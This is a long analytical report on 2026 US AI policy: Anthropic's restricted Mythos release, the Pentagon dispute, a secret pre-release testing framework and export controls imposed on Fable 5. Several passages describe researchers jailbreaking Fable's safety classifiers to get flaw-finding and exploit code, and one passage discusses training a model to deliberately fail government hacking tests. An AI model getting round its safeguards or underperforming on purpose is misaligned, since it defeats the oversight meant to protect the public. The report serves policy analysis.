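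The first partners had Mythos for at least nine weeks before Anthropic put the comparable Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. That was a valuable lead, because a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The lead in security work lasted even longer, because Fable 5 passed some high-risk security requests to a weaker model. But excluded companies could still use the publicly available Opus 4.7, with which users of a new Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. And by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The commercial lead probably mattered most to small security vendors that were in neither company's programme.

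ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, thought it practical to start with the largest vendors but warned that doing so would add to their market power. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argued that fifty companies, however well chosen, could not replace specialists in medical devices, industrial controls and other neglected systems. An attacker with that expertise could use the model on equipment that Anthropic's engineers don't understand. The June expansion partly addressed this criticism by adding hardware and healthcare.

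#### Foreign banks and governments

Banks had the clearest complaint. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named, though a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also been in the programme from the start. Other American banks soon said they had access. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). A week later his colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, argued that European banks needed the model to protect themselves from attacks using similar models (Reuters, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026).

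In May Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, on the threats that Mythos posed to banks. European banks still had no access to the model, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). A briefing tells regulators what kind of attack to expect, but it doesn't find the flaws in a particular bank's software. Japan gained access to the model, according to Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic*. British banks were still without it in mid-July, when a government adviser said this showed that Britain urgently needed its own AI capabilities, according to Seers's Reuters report *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

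### A supply-chain risk that agencies wanted to use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before Mythos appeared. The company's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

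Mythos made that policy awkward within weeks. According to the Politico story, staff from at least two large agencies asked Anthropic for access. The White House budget office told six departments, including Defense, that it was preparing protections so that agencies could use a version of the model. Sources told Axios that by 29 April officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, explained the reversal in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). She said that when one agency's contract terms become policy for the whole administration, other agencies look for exceptions so that a failed negotiation at the Pentagon doesn't bind them.

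#### The objection to 70 more users

That same week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to roughly 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reports that an administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. The reason is less certain, but the *Journal*'s unnamed sources said officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without impairing the government's own use. Citing the *Journal*, The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos.

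A White House official told the *Journal* only that the administration was balancing innovation and security. Anthropic at first declined to comment, then told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional parties with the government. Neither side has published figures that would show whether compute is a constraint.

If the reported reason is correct, the White House was acting partly as a customer protecting its own access to the model. That could still serve security, since government networks also need defending. But it is a different concern from the model spreading, and it worked against organisations that were waiting to fix their own systems. None of the accounts mentions a law that allowed the White House to block the plan. Anthropic nevertheless waited until June, then added more than twice as many organisations after what it called close collaboration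 with several groups, including the US government. The delay may reflect official pressure, but Anthropic may also have needed time to choose and vet members or obtain more computing capacity.

#### The designation in court

On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude as a supply-chain risk. The law defines this as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt it, spy through it or deny its use. The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The judges rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing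 Anthropic for its views on regulation, because the company had refused a contract term the department considered essential.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that it conflicts with a Northern California court's decision on a parallel designation. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case. If the ruling stands, a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks losing its contract and also the business of Pentagon contractors on defence work.

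### Did Anthropic invite the government in?

Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and then chose who could use it, which arguably made government control seem natural. It called the matter a national security issue and offered to work with officials at every level. The list of users gave the White House names it could object to. Within weeks, the administration was considering a formal government review of new models.

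The timing supports this argument only in part. One source told Axios, in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, that a plan for Pentagon testing was under way before Mythos. The model's capabilities also alarmed officials, who would have learned of them from a general release too, perhaps after an attack. The government also became involved in OpenAI's more open system when officials later cleared customers for its GPT-5.6.

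Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have been reckless. Anthropic had no adequate safeguards, almost none of the flaws it had found were patched, and an amateur could get a working attack overnight. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, written on launch day, the programmer Willison (2026) said the restriction "sounds necessary to me". But Anthropic could have delayed general release and still published its criteria for choosing recipients in April, with foreign banks and small security firms able to apply on the same terms as everyone else. Anthropic suggested in its launch announcement that an independent body might eventually run such work. That body would have taken time to set up and could not have created more computing power, but it could have decided openly whether a water company or an intelligence agency should go first.

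## The June 2026 executive order and the unpublished testing framework

Anthropic itself chose who would see Mythos Preview first. Two months later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under its voluntary scheme, the federal government gets access to models first and helps choose who gets it next. The White House has published the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, but officials have refused to publish the framework they wrote to carry it out.

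### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to build a secret test of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The Treasury leads the work with the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency. They must consult the Commerce Department and several White House officials. The order does not mention CAISI, although it already had testing agreements with the main developers.

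Clause (a) creates a "classified benchmarking process" to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which it counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify under this clause.

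Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework in three parts. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, though the order sets no deadline for the answer. Second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive it. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Third, the developer can "collaborate" with the government in choosing those partners, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

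The 30 days therefore run before the release to partners, and general release comes later. Many news reports wrongly describe the window as running before public release, including Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. A legal note on Mondaq describes it correctly. If a developer uses all 30 days and then runs a 13-day partner preview, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, the public gets the model 43 days after the government does. A nine-week partner stage, the length of the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, would make the wait 93 days.

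Clause (c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This promise is weaker than it looks because the president probably didn't have that power anyway. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The clause also limits only section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold by law and prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later, the Center for American Progress called the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of clause (c). The actions did contradict the clause's spirit, but the Commerce Department used a different power, which the order had left intact.

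### From 90 days to 30

The White House consulted developers while drafting the order. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the much smaller Reflection AI, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The draft then gave the government up to 90 days. Some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to unnamed sources in a report carried by The Portland Medium. But more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including Steve Bannon, had just urged him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, Axios reported.

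Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off that day, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" and didn't want to hold back the American lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites two other explanations from Politico: leading chief executives could not attend the ceremony, and David Sacks had taken the industry's objections to the president the night before. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could slow innovation and might later become mandatory.

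The May draft that Trump refused to sign was already voluntary, although some reports, perhaps because of such warnings, describe it as mandatory. The Next Web, for example, refers to "90-day mandatory testing". The leaked text that Gizmodo printed calls the framework voluntary and contains clause (c) word for word. Its 90 days also ran before release to "other trusted partners". Section 3 of the signed order differs in substance from this draft only in cutting the 90 days to 30 and adding the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult. An earlier draft may have been tougher.

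Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 gave the government less time to test models, but it did not clearly make the public less safe. Thirty days is slightly longer than the EU code's minimum of 20 business days, and 14 days would have been about half that minimum. While only the government has a model, banks and hospital-software companies can't use it to find flaws in their own systems. A 90-day window would have made them wait two months longer, unless officials passed on what they found through the vulnerability clearinghouse that the order also set up.

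### The framework of August 2026

The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios's sources said companies returned the draft with proposed changes. On 4 August the White House went through the resulting document with industry staff but did not let them scan or photograph it.

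Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Gao Ya (2026), reporting for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds Google and puts the total at more than ten. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, writes that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. These accounts are consistent if a few small companies attended the meeting but most were never invited.

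The framework's known contents come from people who were briefed on the meetings and spoke to Axios. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

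These terms suit developers, because a leak of an unreleased model would seriously harm the company that made it, and officials who receive a nearly finished version see less of the earlier stages. But nobody has published the companies' proposed changes, so it is unclear which terms they asked for and which officials had intended anyway. The shorter window is the only clear gain for developers since the May draft.

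The framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before. In September, people involved still didn't know how a company should approach the government or who would review its models.

#### Closed models only

The order refers to "AI models", but the framework reportedly uses a narrower definition. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without explaining how to judge the capabilities or the risks. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling the industry, "you know what I mean". According to Axios, the framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open'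 models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models.

The exemption covers the leading Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because their developers publish the weights. A Chinese company with a closed model would have to volunteer it to the NSA, which seems very unlikely.

The exemption has practical arguments in its favor. The US government can't delay a model that a Chinese company is about to put online, and reviewing only American open models would handicap them against Chinese rivals. Open models have also been some months behind the best closed ones. But early review is arguably more useful for open models, because a developer can add filters to a closed model after launch but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Officials may have seen this problem, as The Daily Signal reported on 5 August, a day after the meeting,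 that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

### Why nobody outside can read it

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official acknowledged that it was not classified, but added "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the remark. The non-profit filed the complaint on 1 September, after four agencies failed to produce records it had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The request covered the framework's text, participants and legal basis, but not the classified tests and thresholds.

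The administration has defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still evolving, according to The Daily Signal. The second reason is weak because agencies often publish drafts for comment, as CAISI does with its own guidance.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Its letter covered 30 records with a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The index of withheld records lists:

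- the framework itself (seven pages)
- a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority (seven pages)
- 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access (46 pages)

The government relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets to withhold the framework. That exemption protects only properly classified information, so relying on it is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, unless someone classified the document later. The government also maintained that it could not release any part of the framework. That claim is more plausible for the messages, which draw on developers' confidential customer lists.

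The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the government and Protect Democracy. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and the government had not published the framework. There is no public sign of a revised version. The index lists only the 31 July version, although its other records run to mid-September. A White House official told Axios in September that work with the industry on "implementation" was continuing, so the practice may have changed without any revision to the text.

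### Do secret rules favour large developers?

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that sharing the rules only with the largest AI companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could lead to regulatory capture, in which public decisions are steered to serve the companies being overseen. In *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, Stan (2026) also calls the secret framework an advantage for established companies.

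Large developers commented on the rules before officials finished them, so they could object to terms that would cost them money. They also know whom to call and roughly what officials want to see, so they can plan launches and prepare security accordingly. A new company has to learn all this during its first review, when a mistake would hurt it most.

The advantage is real but limited. Even the companies at the meeting left without a copy of the framework, and their staff have complained to reporters that much remains unclear. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, Axios reported, and so will open-weight developers for now. These companies may gain customers while a larger rival waits for its review. The companies with the most to lose are small developers whose closed models are catching up with the frontier, and those that want to become trusted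 partners but don't know how to qualify.

One reply to the critics is that a secret test is harder to cheat. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail the tasks it expected to see, or stop just short of a published score. This is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not the procedure, since knowing how to appeal against a result wouldn't help a developer cheat on a hacking test. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The coalition also accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts.

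The other reply is that participation is voluntary, so a company that dislikes secret rules can ignore them. If this were entirely true, it would weaken the first reply, because a developer that can stay away has little reason to cheat. But many observers doubt that participation is fully voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order effectively established involuntary preapproval. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that it was a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. Mondaq's legal note more cautiously says that refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation, so taking part may be close to mandatory in practice.

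The order and the May draft support the official position that no legal duty exists, but the June export controls give developers a good reason to act as if one did. A small company therefore needs to see the rules about as much as it would under a licensing law, and it has fewer ways to find out what they are.

### What a small developer cannot plan for

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but she objects that developers can't predict how the review will work. She argues that they should be able to tell before training ends whether a model will need review, how long the review can last, who will get access and how to challenge a decision.

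She points to export controls as a precedent. For decades, the American government published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Companies could check their products against the limits. AI laws have used the amount of computation spent on training in the same way, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an earlier federal rule and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. A developer can estimate this figure in advance with a common rule of thumb:

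training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (learned numbers) on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would know before starting that the model would be above the European threshold and below the old American one.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. As De Mooy notes, more efficient methods can produce the same ability with less computation, and further training can add dangerous skills with little more. The NSA's test of actual hacking ability should be more accurate, but developers can't calculate the result themselves. Officials could publish a computation threshold so that developers know when to expect a review, and use the secret test to decide the outcome.

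The timetable is just as uncertain. The order has no provision for testing that is still under way on day 31. The developer could legally release the model, but might not dare to. De Mooy proposes that the release go ahead by default when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. In a letter of 3 August, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration which officials make these decisions and how a company can submit evidence or appeal. They warned that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may turn to Chinese models.

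A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has no other product to sell would need about $7 million to cover a 43-day wait between giving its model to the government and releasing it to the public. If the partner stage lasts nine weeks and the wait is 93 days, it would need $15.5 million. It would also have to allow for the time the NSA takes to decide whether the model is covered, and that time has no limit. The founders can't tell investors which figure to plan for. OpenAI doesn't know either, but it can cover its expenses with income from its older models while it waits.

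## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that described early government access as voluntary, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days and ended with promises from Anthropic, including wider government access to future models before release.

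Letters and company statements document the order, its legal grounds and the settlement. Accounts of the phone calls behind the order and settlement come mostly from unnamed people, who contradict one another.

### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted members of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the launch date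 several times and that nobody objected.

Some officials were still uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. The list of Mythos users had already damaged trust. The administration had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later informed it of about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom, the company named in other press accounts, denied any such ties.

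Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned this on a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

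Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. David Sacks wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source close to the company denied that it ever refused a fix (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The two sides also disagreed on whether anyone had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. All these accounts are compatible with Anthropic offering to look into the problem but declining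 to take Fable off the market within 90 minutes.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. The National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos, was among the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

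### Amazon's several roles

Amazon supplied Anthropic with computing power, resold its models, belonged to Glasswing and had invested at least $13 billion in the company. It also develops its own AI models, so a suspension of Fable could in principle help it win customers.

These interests conflict. Amazon stood to lose cloud revenue and some of the value of its investment, so deliberate sabotage is an unlikely explanation. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. It isn't clear that he expected export controls to follow. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. At a later congressional hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny a report about Jassy's role, according to S&P Global.

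Whatever Amazon's motives, the arrangement had a weakness. Amazon had early access to Mythos and a large commercial stake in Anthropic, and senior officials acted within about a day of receiving its technical report. Government testers had examined the same safeguards before the launch, but none of the accounts of that Friday mentions officials asking them for a second opinion.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

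Officials described the jailbreak as a severe danger. Sacks wrote that it could give someone an operable "cyber weapon", and officials told Fox Business that it gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic described something much smaller. It said Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

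The design of Fable's safeguards helps explain how the two sides could disagree about the same report. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin, so a jailbreak can get past the classifiers and reach only harmless material. Anthropic said Amazon's finding was a jailbreak of this kind, calling it a "borderline case" involving routine defensive work.

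The evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the report contained. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read it and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also described the reported abilities as not cutting-edge. Anthropic showed Moussouris the report and made the comparison with weaker models itself. But those models are on sale, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the result, and the government has not published a test that contradicts it.

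Even with this comparison, officials had reason to be cautious. Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and outsiders had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards within days. On 12 June nobody could rule out that the same method would expose something worse. According to Anthropic, two weeks of joint work later found no evidence that it did. The uncertainty would have justified a short pause while both sides ran tests.

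The jailbreak does not explain the order that Lutnick sent. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the letter restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Fable would have stayed on sale in the United States with the flaw unfixed. A weakness in Fable's safeguards also does not explain the controls on Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards. The earlier dispute over foreign organisations on the Mythos list fits that part of the order better, although no official has given it as the reason.

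Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe when he publicly cited the controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. An administration official told Axios that other developers' models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That may be true of the models' full abilities, but several of them shared the abilities described in Amazon's report.

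### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The department often sends such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. These letters let the government act quickly because they take effect at once and need no public consultation.

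Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation, the military-intelligence rule, lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

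The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. When an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the rule treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Releasing the technology to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco offices therefore counted as an export to Canada.

Both powers fit the order badly. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country, including allies, and did not specify which military-intelligence uses concerned him. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the 2018 act's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technology. They also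 asked about the evidence for the risk and the criteria for lifting the controls.

#### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Most lawyers who wrote about the order doubted that answering a question from a user abroad exports the model. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the text goes to a server, the model runs there, and an answer comes back. The model's weights, source code and design stay where they were.

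The Commerce Department's own past statements are the main reason for doubt. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that the opinions were still on the department's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

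The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this practice, called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Buyers receive ordinary software as object code, the form that a computer runs, and a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct some of the human-readable source code from it. The export rules nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an AI model's answers one.

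Lawyers also raised free speech concerns, because courts have treated published computer code as protected expression. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

#### The best case for the government

The order is easier to defend as a control on the model's answers. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some tools for cyberattacks. If a foreign user gets instructions for building such a tool from Fable, Anthropic has plainly released that information. For this reason, Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. Just Security had made a related point about missile guidance and radar, arguing that an adversary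 who can get controlled information by asking a public model doesn't need to steal its weights.

The government would next have to justify blocking every answer, including the harmless ones, by showing that Fable's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest and that only a complete block would work until Anthropic repaired them. It could similarly defend the worldwide scope by arguing that a Chinese or Russian intelligence officer can open an account from a third country under a false name. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the fear of foreign military use.

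This is a reasonable case for a narrower order, but Lutnick did not make it in his letter. The letter named the two models as the controlled items, rather than particular kinds of answer, and did not identify the controlled tools that the answers might help to build. The argument also depends on the filters having failed in a way that matters, and the technical evidence is weakest on that point. The weights would have been much easier to control under existing law, but ordinary users never receive them. An order controlling the weights would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company probably needed to fix the problem.

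### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but a customer challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with employees in Canada, makes software for litigation and had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the models' output was "informational material", which another federal law protects from some emergency economic restrictions.

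No judge ruled on these issues because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Diana Shutzer, one of those lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The lack of a ruling helps the department, which can send a similar letter to another developer, whose lawyers will be able to raise the same doubts but have no decision to cite. A court would need weeks or months to settle the question, while the developer loses revenue every day, so the next dispute may well end in a private settlement too.

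### Partial release and withdrawal

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks reached an impasse by Tuesday, then resumed and continued daily. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5.

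An annex to the letter listed about 100 American companies and federal agencies that no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to a copy of the letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In April the White House had objected to Anthropic's choice of new Mythos users without citing any law that let it block them. For four days in June, the commerce secretary decided which organisations could use Mythos 5 without a licence, under controls backed by criminal penalties.

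The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also said that CAISI had praised both the old safeguards and the new ones. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose supposed failure had led to the order.

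The new classifier seems to add little protection against the abilities in Amazon's report, because Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The classifier may still be useful if someone extends the technique to more dangerous work.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low for added ability, since weaker models could do the same. On 12 June, such a scale would have let both sides discuss how serious the finding was, rather than just Anthropic's attitude.

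### Did the order buy access?

Lutnick's letter of 30 June is based on three commitments by Anthropic. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a copy of the letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that the department could bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted in Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman).

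Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day, without marking which parts were new. A comparison with what was already public gives a rough division:

| Commitment | Already in place | Apparently new or larger |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models and safeguards | Testing agreement since 2024; government tests of Fable before launch | "Expanded" access; Anthropic staff working alongside the testers |
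| Sharing information about jailbreaks and misuse | Information sharing with CAISI | Threat reports before publication; a place in the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June executive order |
| Resources for joint research | Research with CAISI | Dedicated teams; a "significant" share of computing power |
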